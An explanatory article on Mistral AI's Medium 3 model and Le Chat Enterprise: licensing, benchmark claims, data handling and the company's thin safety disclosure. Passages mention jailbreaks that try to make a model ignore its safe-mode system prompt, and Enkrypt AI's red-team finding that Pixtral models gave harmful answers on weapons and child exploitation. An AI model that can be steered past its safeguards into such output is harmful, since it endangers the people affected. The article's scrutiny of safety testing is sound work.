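# Mistral Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise: The May 2025 Launch and Its Safety Disclosure

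## Mistral AI and the model it launched on 7 May 2025

Mistral AI is a Paris company that develops large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023. According to the company's history page, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, they wanted to create a European developer that would stay open while the big technology firms were closing off. Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and became known for models that anyone could download. By 2025 it also sold models that the public could not download. It launched one of these, Mistral Medium 3, on 7 May 2025, the same day as Le Chat Enterprise, a workplace assistant built on the new model.

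### Weights and who holds them

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. If the developer puts the weights online for download, the model is open-weight. Outsiders can then inspect and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the developer and the customers it licenses. Everyone else sends requests over the internet to a service that runs the model for them. Contrary Research found that, as of September 2025, most of Mistral's open models were its smaller ones. Mistral released them under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits nearly any use, while businesses had to pay for its "premier" models.

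A company that self-hosts a model, or runs it "on-premises", keeps it on machines it controls, so prompts and answers need not reach the developer. Open weights make self-hosting simple, but a developer can also give closed weights to a paying customer, as Mistral offered to do with Medium 3.

A model card is a short account of a model's properties, intended uses, test results and limits. Some developers also publish a system card, a longer report on safety evaluations and safeguards. Safety evaluations test whether a model gives harmful output or has dangerous abilities, whereas the usual benchmarks in coding or mathematics measure how useful it is. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes safety evaluations of the model against which Mistral measured Medium 3. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, tested six successive versions of the model for abilities that could help someone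 build weapons of mass destruction, for hacking skill and for the capacity to act autonomously. It also classified the model's answers to borderline requests as helpful answers, policy violations, appropriate refusals or unnecessary refusals.

Mistral released no safety results with Medium 3. NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* (2025), has a link labelled "Model Card" that leads to Mistral's launch announcement.

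### What customers could buy

Medium 3 takes text and images as input and returns text. Its context window, the amount of material it can consider at once, is 128,000 tokens, or about 95,000 English words. A token is a word or part of one. NVIDIA's *Build Agents and Understand Long Docs with Mistral Medium 3* describes it as a dense model that supports more than 45 languages. A dense model uses all its weights to produce each token.

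Little else about how the model was built is public. Mistral did not disclose how many weights it has. NVIDIA's catalogue page lists every item on training data as "Undisclosed", and Mistral's help centre has a general policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets". The *Mistral Transparency Report*, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models checked what the company had disclosed about Medium 3, quotes that policy. The report also found no figures for the computing power, energy or money that went into training.

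The hardware does imply a rough upper limit on the model's size. Mistral said that the model could run on four or more GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), and NVIDIA lists its H100 as the test hardware. Four H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold 320 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a dense model must have fewer than 160 billion weights to fit. At one byte per weight, the limit is 320 billion. The true size could be well below both limits.

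In *Medium is the new large*, a blog note from launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the self-hosting option was more interesting than the price. A company that wanted to run Medium 3 in its own data centre had to contact Mistral, which licensed the model privately. NVIDIA's version comes in containers, which are bundles of software ready to start on the customer's machines. The weights are then stored on the customer's disks, but the model stays closed because the contract requires the customer to keep them secret.

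The 2026 version of Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* requires customers with access to weights to treat them as "highly confidential", protect them at least as strictly as their own secrets of similar sensitivity, and report any leak immediately. The terms that Stanford CRFM had examined earlier for its report also used the phrase "highly confidential". Separate terms for products on a customer's infrastructure provide for audits and allow Mistral AI to order the destruction of unauthorised copies. So a bank with a licence could run Medium 3 behind its own firewall, while a researcher without one could only send it questions and read the answers.

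Licensed customers could run the model and continue training it on their own data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI adds Medium 3 to its family of models* (2025). Mistral said its first test customers were in financial services, energy and healthcare.

Everyone else could use Medium 3 through Mistral's online service, at $0.40 per million tokens of input and $2 per million of output. Mistral advertised the model as up to eight times cheaper than leading alternatives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and $15, as Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* confirms. That is exactly 7.5 times as much for both input and output, so "eight" is a generous rounding. SiliconANGLE mistakenly printed an output price of $20.80 for Medium 3, which would have been more than Claude's. Other rivals were closer in price. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at $2.50 and $10, cost about six times as much as Medium 3 for input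 and five times as much for output, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini cost about the same as Medium 3.

Mistral ended its launch post by hinting at a model with open weights. It said it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks and was "excited to 'open' up what's to come". Mistral Large 3 arrived about seven months later, in December 2025, under Apache 2.0. This time the company disclosed the model's size, which is 675 billion weights in total with 41 billion active at a time, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Medium 3 remained closed until Mistral retired it in favour of Medium 3.5 in 2026.

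### Did it reach 90% of Claude?

Mistral's main performance claim was that Medium 3 achieved over 90% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance, according to The Decoder's *EU's leading AI startup Mistral unveils Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise*. NVIDIA's catalogue page reproduces the 14 benchmark results that Mistral published in support. The last column here gives Medium 3's score divided by Claude's.

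| Benchmark | What it tests | Medium 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 92.1 | 92.1 | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench (v6) | Contest programming | 30.3 | 36.0 | **84%** |
| MultiPL-E | Programs in several languages | 81.4 | 83.4 | 98% |
| ArenaHard | Difficult user requests | 97.1 | 93.2 | 104% |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 89.4 | 91.8 | 97% |
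| Math500 | Competition mathematics | 91.0 | 83.0 | 110% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 57.1 | 69.7 | **82%** |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge across subjects | 77.2 | 80.0 | 97% |
| RULER 32K | Use of long texts | 96.0 | 95.7 | 100% |
| RULER 128K | Use of very long texts | 90.2 | 93.8 | 96% |
| MMMU | College questions with images | 66.1 | 71.3 | 93% |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 95.3 | 84.3 | 113% |
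| AI2D | Science diagrams | 93.7 | 78.8 | 119% |
| ChartQA | Charts | 82.6 | 76.3 | 108% |

The model meets the threshold on twelve of the fourteen tests and falls short on LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. The ratios average almost exactly 100%, so the claim holds comfortably for the average but not for every test. The two failures are awkward because Mistral had singled out coding and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) as the areas where the model stood out.

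The threshold of 90% of Claude's score is also easy to reach. Mistral's table has scores for four other rivals, and two of them, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, also reach it on twelve of the fourteen benchmarks and miss it on the same two as Medium 3. On ten of the benchmarks, every rival with a score reaches it. Only LiveCodeBench, MultiPL-E, GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro separate the models at this threshold, and Medium 3 misses it on two of those four. Ratios of raw scores also make the weaker model look closer to the stronger one when guessing earns marks. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Counting only the points above that, Medium 3 has 72% of Claude's score.

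*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's June paper on the reasoning model it built from Medium 3, retested Medium 3 and reported scores of 59.6 on GPQA and 30.0 on LiveCodeBench. These are 86% and 83% of Claude's scores in the launch table, so the two misses were not chance results of a single run. The paper also includes Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark missing from the launch table. Medium 3 scored 28.9 on it, while DeepSeek-v3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 49.6 according to its developer.

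Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer immediately or reason at length first, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Mistral listed one score per test in its table without specifying the mode. The scores are probably from the immediate mode, which is a reasonable match for Medium 3 because Medium 3 was not a reasoning model. But Anthropic reported that extended thinking notably improved Claude's results in mathematics and science, and it charged the same price per token in both modes. A customer choosing between the two products could therefore have had a stronger Claude than the one in the table, though the extra thinking tokens would have added to the bill.

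Mistral's explanation leaves unclear how it obtained its rivals' scores. It wrote that it used other providers' numbers "wherever available" and its own testing otherwise, but in the next sentence it attributed the results on all benchmarks to "the same internal evaluation pipeline". Both statements cannot be true of the whole table. Meta had published its own scores for Maverick, which can be compared with Mistral's. Meta's page *Llama 4* lists 73.4 on MMMU and 94.4 on DocVQA, where Mistral printed 71.8 and 94.1. The page also lists a score of 69.8 in its reasoning rows under a second "DocVQA" label. This score is almost certainly for GPQA Diamond, which Meta mentions in its notes but which is otherwise missing from the table. Mistral printed 61.1 for that benchmark.

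At least for Maverick, then, Mistral seems to have run the tests itself even where the developer's numbers were available. This is arguably fairer, since every model faces the same conditions, but readers have to trust Mistral's set-up. Stanford CRFM found that the company had not released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. It is also unclear whether the model was given worked examples before the GPQA and MMLU Pro tests. NVIDIA lists the results as "0-shot", meaning that it was given none, while Stanford CRFM recorded the same scores as "5-shot".

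Mistral also reported what it called third-party human evaluations, in which people compared answers from two models and picked the better one. On coding, Medium 3 won 40% of its comparisons with Claude, 37.5% with DeepSeek, 50% with GPT-4o, 69.23% with Command A (from the Canadian company Cohere) and 81.82% with Maverick. It also won most of its comparisons with Maverick on images and in each of five languages.

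These figures come without sample sizes, but the decimals suggest that the samples were small. For example, 81.82% is 9 out of 11, 69.23% is 9 out of 13, and the 64.71% for Arabic is 11 out of 17. All eleven results match fractions with denominators of 17 or less, although only about one in a hundred possible two-decimal percentages does. Multiples such as 18 out of 22 would give the same figures, but large surveys would be unlikely to produce eleven such fractions. If the coding comparison with Maverick was based on 11 judgements, the 95% confidence interval for Medium 3's win rate runs from about 48% to 98%, so the two models could be equally good.

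Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, provides a measurement that Mistral did not control. Its GPQA Diamond figure for Medium 3 is 60%, close to Mistral's second measurement. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* page lists the model as 25th on the overall scale, out of the 115 models the group was tracking at the time of release. Medium 3 has the same overall score as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the direct predecessor of the Claude model Mistral had chosen for comparison. By that measure, Mistral was offering roughly the capability of the previous Claude generation at a fraction of the price, with the option of running the model in-house.

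## Le Chat Enterprise: where the software runs and who controls the data

Le Chat was Mistral's general chat assistant, a rival to ChatGPT. The Enterprise version could also search a company's own files, and Mistral marketed it with the promise that customers would keep control of those files. Mistral AI's *Introducing Le Chat Enterprise* (2025) appeared on launch day, when the features were two weeks from complete.

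### Searching files without opening them to everyone

At first, Le Chat Enterprise could search Google Drive, Gmail, Google Calendar and Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive. Software called a connector linked the assistant to each service, and Mistral promised templates for customers who wanted to build their own connectors. Employees could keep libraries of documents for the assistant to analyse and cite. They could also build agents, assistants set up for one routine task, without writing code. Mistral's engineers would adapt models to a customer's needs, and audit logs would record activity in the system.

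A search tool like this can expose files that were safe only because nobody looked for them. SharePoint and Google Drive attach an access control list (ACL) to each file, which names the people and groups who may open it. Mistral promised "strict ACL adherence", which should mean that the assistant checks the list before it retrieves a file. If a salesman asked about a contract that only the legal department may open, the search would skip the file and the model would never receive its text. The check has to come before retrieval because nobody can rely on a language model not to reveal text it has received.

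The announcement does not explain how the assistant checks an employee's access to files. In such products, the assistant commonly either searches with the employee's own login, so that SharePoint filters the results, or copies the files and their access lists into its own index. An index is faster but can be out of date, so an employee who has lost access to a file might still find it until the index is updated.

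An ACL also stops protecting text once the assistant has quoted it. Users can share a conversation through a link, and under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) anyone who obtains the link can read it. Mistral does not monitor who does. A lawyer who shares a chat that quotes a restricted contract has in effect shared that part of the contract. Stanford CRFM also found an entry in Mistral's changelog about a measure against a flaw in Le Chat that could leak data.

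By spring 2026, Le Chat Enterprise included single sign-on (one company login for all services) and permissions based on an employee's role, according to Mistral AI's *What features are included in le Chat Enterprise?* In June 2026, Mistral gave administrators finer control over connectors, letting them set access for each workspace and switch off individual tools, according to Mistral AI's *Bringing more control over your connectors*. Mistral had more than 60 ready-made connectors by then.

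Le Chat is now called Vibe. Mistral AI's *Le Chat is now Vibe* said that users' accounts and conversations would carry over. Vibe has a chat mode, a coding mode and a "Work" mode that carries out longer tasks across a user's apps. As of December 2026, the product page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Vibe (formerly Le Chat)*, shows it with Mistral Large 4, not a Medium model. Companies can still buy an Enterprise version, and Mistral AI still offers to run its models on the customer's premises, in the customer's private cloud or in Mistral AI's own cloud.

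### One question about a contract

Suppose a company lawyer asks when the firm can cancel its contract with a supplier. The assistant searches SharePoint, finds the contract and copies the relevant clauses into the prompt along with her question. The prompt now contains confidential text that the lawyer never typed, and it goes to whichever machine runs the model that writes the answer.

VentureBeat reported at launch that companies could search private data without releasing it to third parties, but Mistral is itself a third party, so this depends on which version they buy. A Mistral AI help page from spring 2026, *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS*, describes three versions.

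The Serverless version runs on servers that many customers share. The lawyer's prompt travels to Mistral, which holds the weights and stores the conversation. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) limits access to authorised staff who need the data for their jobs, and says Mistral keeps Le Chat conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account. But the policy is for individuals. When a company processes personal data in its business, it is the "data controller", which decides how and why to use the data, and Mistral is a "processor" acting on its behalf. A separate agreement covers that relationship. According to the version Stanford CRFM quoted, personal data becomes inaccessible 30 days after the service ends.

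Mistral may use automated monitoring on this infrastructure to enforce its rules. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* forbids content related to weapons development and human trafficking, among other things. The customer can also check its audit logs for misuse.

In the Cloud version, Mistral manages a private cloud for one customer and isolates that customer's models, tools and infrastructure from everyone else's. This should prevent a fault from showing the lawyer's prompt to another company. It does not prevent Mistral from gaining access, because Mistral runs the machines. The November 2025 terms distinguish only between Mistral's infrastructure and the customer's, so the monitoring clause probably applies to Cloud too.

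With the self-hosted version, prompts stay on the customer's own machines. The customer holds the model weights under licence, keeps the logs and is the only party in a position to notice misuse. Self-hosting the model does not change where the customer's files are stored, so a contract in SharePoint Online remains on Microsoft's servers.

The entries for the private cloud in this table are inferences from Mistral's role as its operator.

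| | Shared servers | Private cloud run by Mistral | Customer's infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Mistral | Mistral | Customer, under licence |
| Who can see the prompt? | Mistral and the customer | Mistral and the customer | Customer |
| Who keeps logs? | Mistral, with audit logs for the customer | Mistral, with audit logs for the customer | Customer |
| Who can detect misuse? | Mistral and the customer | Probably both | Customer |

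Mistral still learns a few things about self-hosted use. If a licence limits the number of users, pages or machines, the customer must report its count every quarter. The terms also allow a yearly audit, with ten business days' notice, that gives Mistral access to the customer's premises and computers. These checks protect Mistral's licence fees and model weights, but they would be a poor way to catch an employee who asks the model for help with a crime.

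The terms of 25 March 2026 added a clause to the November version that allows Mistral AI to compile "aggregated or anonymized" statistics from usage events, performance figures, billing and feedback, including for products that run on the customer's own machines. The help page had promised that all data in the self-hosted version would stay inside the customer's infrastructure. Both can be true if only totals leave that infrastructure, but the clause does not specify how Mistral collects the figures, which a customer with strict secrecy rules would want in writing.

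### A European cloud as a middle course

A company can also run the software on a third-party cloud. The best-documented case is OUTSCALE, the cloud business of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. In *A New Era of Sovereign AI*, Dassault Systèmes announced on 26 November 2025 that Le Chat Enterprise was available there for regulated industries and public bodies in Europe. "Sovereign" here means that a European company operates the cloud under European law. OUTSCALE also sells the underlying model. According to OUTSCALE's *Mistral Medium*, each customer gets its own virtual machine and GPUs. The infrastructure has the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification, a French government security standard for cloud services.

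When customers buy through a partner like this, Mistral AI has no access to the infrastructure or the data, according to its terms of 28 May 2026, except for material that a customer includes in a support request and the partner passes on. When Mistral hands over a model's weights, it watermarks the copy so that it can trace a leak, but it says the watermark gives it no access to the copy or the customer's data. The lawyer's employer must now trust OUTSCALE, which runs the machines, instead of Mistral.

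The announcement shows that the product was on sale at OUTSCALE, but it names no customer, so it doesn't show that anyone had bought it. Mistral AI's *Build Enterprise Agents, Workflows & Apps in Mistral Studio* (2026) names two banks, ABANCA and BNP Paribas, as users of Studio, the company's platform for building AI applications, but they do not necessarily use the assistant.

### Which conversations Mistral may train on

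Companies worry that a model trained on their conversations could later repeat their secrets to someone else. Mistral has generally not trained its models on data from customers with business subscriptions, though the exceptions have changed several times.

The terms of service that Stanford CRFM examined in 2025 allowed Mistral to train on conversations from the free, Pro and Student plans unless the user had opted out. Regardless of plan, Mistral could also train on feedback that users gave in Le Chat, and on data that its automated moderation had flagged or that fell under its rules on illegal content. A law firm that handles violent crime could plausibly trigger such a flag in its ordinary work.

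From 28 November 2025, Mistral AI's privacy policy ruled out training on questions and answers from Le Chat Team, Le Chat Enterprise and the paid APIs, through which customers' own software sends requests to a model. The policy still listed feedback as training material, with no exception for business plans, and defined it to include the question and answer being rated. If the lawyer clicks "thumbs down" because the answer misread the cancellation clause, she may send Mistral the clause itself. Additional terms of the same date gave Mistral AI a perpetual right to improve its products using content that a customer reports as prohibited.

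New commercial terms followed on 5 August 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary from a service that archives companies' terms, reports that whether Mistral trains on customer data now depends on each product's default setting. Experimental "Labs" and "Preview" models are an exception, and opting out elsewhere does not cover them. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* says in a later summary that customers can prevent training through Labs models by activating zero data retention, which seems to conflict with the first summary. It is safest to keep confidential material out of experimental models.

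According to ConductAtlas, the August revision also removed an exception for breaches of confidentiality from Mistral's cap on liability. That change would limit what a customer could recover after a leak to its payments over the previous twelve months, which could be far less than the damage from a leaked contract. The partner terms of May 2026 exempt such breaches from the cap, but Mistral has no access to the customer's data in that arrangement. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

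On 25 September 2026, Mistral removed customers' right to object to a material update and keep the old terms for up to twelve months. Customers must now accept the update or stop using the product, according to ConductAtlas. A company that chose Mistral for its data terms therefore has less assurance that those terms will last. ConductAtlas's *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* page records a new version of the additional terms from the same day, with changes mostly to wording and structure.

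Mistral AI's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*, a help page from about September 2026, gives the current defaults for training on user data. Mistral may train on ordinary Vibe users' conversations unless they opt out. Enterprise customers start opted out, and only an administrator can opt them in. The API has a separate setting, so a company that has turned off training in one product still has to check the other.

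### Who watches for misuse

A developer can store data without training on it. Under the November 2025 privacy policy, Mistral normally keeps API requests and answers for 30 days to look for abuse. For customers with "zero data retention", Mistral deletes the text once it has produced the answer. The 2025 terms that Stanford CRFM quotes also exempt these customers from abuse monitoring. The privacy policy mentions zero data retention only for APIs. BAA Atlas' *Does Mistral Le Chat train on your data?*, a compilation of vendors' terms and a weaker source, says that Le Chat cannot offer it because the assistant depends on its stored history.

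If the lawyer's employer builds its own contract tool on the API and turns on zero retention, Mistral neither keeps her prompt nor checks it for abuse. The same is true if the employer hosts the model itself. In both cases the customer has to prevent misuse, and the September 2026 terms quoted by ConductAtlas make the customer "solely responsible" for activity on its account and infrastructure. Under the partner terms, a customer that turns off Mistral's output filters is also solely responsible for what the model produces.

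*Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports an argument for this arrangement from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who warns that providers of closed models retain customers' data and compete with them. It also notes that his advice leads to Mistral's own products. The other arguments for the arrangement are inferences. A hospital or law firm may have legal duties of confidentiality that rule out keeping a 30-day copy on someone else's servers. It also knows its employees by name, can see which files they opened and can discipline them, whereas Mistral would see only text from an account. For most office work, the employer is therefore probably better placed to judge whether someone asking about fraud is investigating it or committing it.

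However, an employer may not check its logs. Small firms often have nobody to read them, and a dishonest administrator can delete them. A developer that monitors many customers can also notice the same attack at ten companies when each company sees only one odd request. Mistral's terms partly make up for this with models that it classifies as posing "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most capable ones. Customers must report serious incidents with these models to Mistral AI within 48 hours, but they can report only what they notice. The partner terms also forbid customers to carry out "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of the products, which makes it harder for them to check the safeguards they depend on.

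Confidentiality and monitoring can be partly compatible. In principle, an automated filter can check a prompt while the model processes it and keep no copy. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing alongside its zero-retention offer for frontier models in August 2026. Anthropic judged stored records necessary for its strongest models and has kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days since 9 June 2026, even for customers with zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Its other models are exempt.

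That exemption suggests that the lack of monitoring matters less for Medium 3, which is roughly equal to a Claude model from 2024 and far less capable than the models for which Anthropic now requires records. An employer's own controls are a reasonable safeguard at that level, provided that someone has tested what the model will do. Those tests matter more without outside monitoring, and Mistral had published no results from such tests at launch.

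The problem is greater for more capable models, especially those anyone can download. In October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model it promotes for coding and cybersecurity, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Mistral cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies, so it needed to find any dangerous abilities before the release.

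## What Mistral published about the model's safety, May to December 2025

Mistral's announcement of Le Chat Enterprise contains the word "safety" twice. Mistral promised that connections to a company's files would ensure "full data protection and safety", and it offered its engineers' help with "deployment, solutioning, safety, and beyond". Neither passage covers how Medium 3 might respond to a harmful request, such as an employee asking how to break into a colleague's account.

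The other product pages don't report a safety evaluation either. Mistral's documentation page for Medium 3, at least in its 2026 version, lists only features such as function calling and batch processing. NVIDIA's catalogue page ends with a note on ethics, in which NVIDIA advises developers to check with their "internal model team" that the model meets their industry's requirements and to deal with unforeseen misuse.

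### A score of 18 out of 100

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities looked for safety results more systematically in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). They scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what each had disclosed. They assessed each company on one leading model, which for Mistral was Medium 3. Stanford CRFM's transparency report is the Mistral part of this index.

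The researchers asked 23 developers to fill in a report on themselves, and seven did. Mistral did not, so they compiled its report from public documents. An AI agent helped with the search and found relevant material that the human team had missed on 12 indicators. Two people then scored each indicator independently. Before publishing, the team sent every company its draft scores and invited a response, so Mistral could have pointed out any published test the team had overlooked.

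Mistral scored 18, against an average of 40.69. Only xAI and Midjourney scored lower, with 14 each. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Writer also sells a closed-weight model to businesses, so neither closed weights nor corporate customers explain Mistral's low score.

Mistral had scored 55 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable. For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept only nine unchanged. The 2024 edition also relied on company reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. Still, the new indicators applied to every company, and Amazon lost only 2 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Those three had submitted reports, but Anthropic finished above the average without submitting one.

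Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. It earned six points on the 30 indicators about the model and its release, and twelve on the 36 about how people use it.

Mistral scored zero on indicators 47 to 55, which cover risks, risk evaluations and "mitigations", here meaning changes made late in training to reduce the risks. It also scored zero on indicator 58, which covers risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer would delay or cancel a release. It did get the point for publishing capability evaluations.

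| What the developer had to publish | Companies that did, out of 13 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests (44) | 12 | Yes |
| A list of the risks it considered (47) | 9 | No |
| Results of risk tests (48) | 4 | No |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests (49) | 1 | No |
| Outside bodies that tested the model before release (50) | 2 | No |
| Parties under contract to test for risks (51) | 5 | No |
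| Mitigations added in training (52) | 8 | No |
| The risk that each mitigation addresses (53) | 5 | No |
| The measured effect of the mitigations (54) | 3 | No |
| Code and prompts for repeating those measurements (55) | 0 | No |
| Risk thresholds (58) | 7 | No |

The count for indicator 50 is inferred from the scores for the whole risk category. The other counts come from the text of the index.

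Mistral published no risk results, but neither did most of the 13 companies in the index. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI received that point. Mistral's failure to list the risks at all was more unusual, since nine companies listed theirs. The researchers asked for little on risk results. Their sample answer is five numbers, each giving the share of attacks that succeeded for one risk on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

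Under the scoring rules that Stanford CRFM printed beside each score, a developer can earn some of these points by stating that it did nothing. It gets the point for thresholds if it says it doesn't use any, and the point for outside testers if it says there were none. This is true of seven of the ten indicators on which Mistral scored zero here, so a few such sentences would have raised its score to 25. Mistral scored zero because it didn't disclose this information, and it may have tested carefully or not at all.

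### Three points for forbidding tests

The same rule helped Mistral on indicators 77 to 79, which cover a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws), a procedure for reporting flaws, and a "safe harbor" (a promise not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith). Mistral got all three points because its terms of service forbid vulnerability testing. Stanford CRFM reasoned that a company with such a ban has disclosed that it has none of the three.

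The reasoning is a little loose, because a company could forbid testing in general and still invite selected researchers. But anyone using the 18 points to measure good practice should subtract these three, leaving 15.

The point for detecting machine-written content also looks generous. Stanford CRFM awarded it because Mistral's terms mention a watermark, but that watermark is for tracing leaked copies of the model and wouldn't help a teacher or an editor recognise text Medium 3 wrote. Similarly, Mistral's only point in the mitigations category was for protecting its weights from theft.

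### The tools Mistral gave its customers

Mistral did better on safeguards that customers could add themselves, earning four of five points (80%), slightly above the average of 75%, though one of the four was for the watermark.

The main tool was a moderation service, a classifier that Mistral built from Ministral 8B, one of its small models. It sorts text into nine categories of harm, including hate, illegal activities and unqualified advice. A customer's software can send it a user's request or the model's answer and block whatever it flags. Mistral's documentation describes the service as detecting harmful text, but Medium 3 also accepts images. A bank that runs Medium 3 on its own servers to keep prompts private would have to send those prompts out for checking, unless Mistral also licensed it the classifier.

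API customers could also switch on a "safe mode", which added a system prompt to steer the model away from risky or inappropriate content. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. Safe mode was cheap and easy to use, but it depended on the model obeying the instruction, and users seeking harmful content often try to make the model ignore it. Mistral also published advice on writing system prompts and on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

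The terms of service list prohibited uses of the model, ban children under 13 from using it, and give an email address for reporting illegal content. Mistral described how it enforces these rules, mostly through automated monitoring, but Stanford CRFM found no figures on how often it had taken action.

These rules apply to users, and Mistral published nothing comparable on how Medium 3 itself should behave, such as which requests it should refuse. Mistral was the only one of the 13 companies to score zero on the four indicators covering model behavior. One of the four fit Medium 3 poorly because it concerns the intermediate reasoning that a model produces before answering, and Medium 3 was not a reasoning model. Any developer could have met the other three.

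Two more publications from 2025 add detail about Mistral's models but not about the risks of Medium 3. The June *Magistral* paper, on the reasoning model Mistral trained from Medium 3, disclosed that Medium 3 came with a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the model can use. Stanford CRFM cited the paper for this detail but not for any of the risk indicators. Mistral also published a study of another model's environmental impact. Stanford CRFM linked to it under energy use and carbon emissions but awarded no points because the study gave no figures for Medium 3.

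### Did Mistral test the model and keep the results?

Mistral probably ran at least some tests on Medium 3. *Child abuse prevention*, an undated page on its legal website, says the company joined an initiative led by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Mistral committed to stress-testing its models throughout development for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, and to assessing them before putting them on its platform. The commitments cover text as well as images, so they apply to a model like Medium 3. If they were in force by May 2025 and Mistral kept them, it had test results for Medium 3 when the model launched.

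Mistral also promised to publish progress reports and to include a section on child safety in its model cards. The documentation page for Medium 3 has no such section, and NVIDIA's "Model Card" link leads only to the launch announcement. The commitments page seems unfinished, with "insert Thorn resource here" where a link should be.

Mistral made no promise about other dangers, such as help with hacking or weapons, that was specific enough to suggest which tests it ran. Mistral said it withheld information about its training data because the data are proprietary. That reason doesn't apply to safety results, which Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without revealing how to build the model. Stanford CRFM's report contains no statement from Mistral on why it published no risk evaluation.

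Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial motive that would apply to any developer, since capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help people who sue over harm it caused. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, is harsher. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) states that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI and at times dismiss them. Both explanations are plausible, and neither comes from Mistral.

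Customers have no published results to rely on, and Mistral's terms restrict their own testing. NVIDIA advises them to check the model for their own purposes, and Mistral's guidelines for customising models include safety evaluations. But the natural way to find out whether a model will help a criminal is to try to get past its safeguards, and the terms forbid "circumventing, or bypassing security or moderation mechanisms". A large customer could presumably negotiate permission, but a university researcher who tried this with an ordinary account would be breaking the contract.

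In May 2025 Enkrypt AI reported that two other Mistral models, Pixtral models that accept images and text, were far more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give harmful answers, including on child sexual exploitation and on chemical and biological weapons. Enkrypt sells security products for AI systems, so alarming results are good for its business. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the findings. Enkrypt did not test Medium 3. Its report is a reason to want the same tests on Medium 3, which came from the same company in the same period and also accepts images, but it doesn't show how Medium 3 would perform.

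In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute likewise urged Mistral to improve its "weak safety benchmark performance". The recommendation does not specify a model, so it is not a result for Medium 3 or 3.1 either.

### The promise Mistral made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, about a year before the launch, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Mistral, had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI safety. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that each would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* dates that summit to 10 and 11 February 2025, so the deadline passed about three months before Mistral released Medium 3.

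The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They would explain how they planned to stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, would not release a model. They also agreed to explain the role of outsiders in assessing risks and to encourage third parties to find and report flaws. They could withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They were still supposed to share those details with trusted bodies such as their own governments, so Mistral may have told the French government more than it told its customers.

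*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, includes published frameworks from twelve companies and names Mistral among six signatories that had not published one. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, had reached a similar verdict on Mistral a week after the summit. It used a stricter standard and also faulted Meta and xAI, both of which METR lists as having published a framework.

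Stanford CRFM gave Mistral a point for its commitments to governments because the company had signed the Seoul text and the EU's Code of Practice. The indicator covers only which commitments a company has made.

The Seoul commitments cover only "frontier AI", which they define as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Mistral could argue that the commitments never applied to Medium 3, which ranked 25th on Epoch AI's scale when it came out. But that argument would be hard to reconcile with Mistral's marketing, which called the model "frontier-class".

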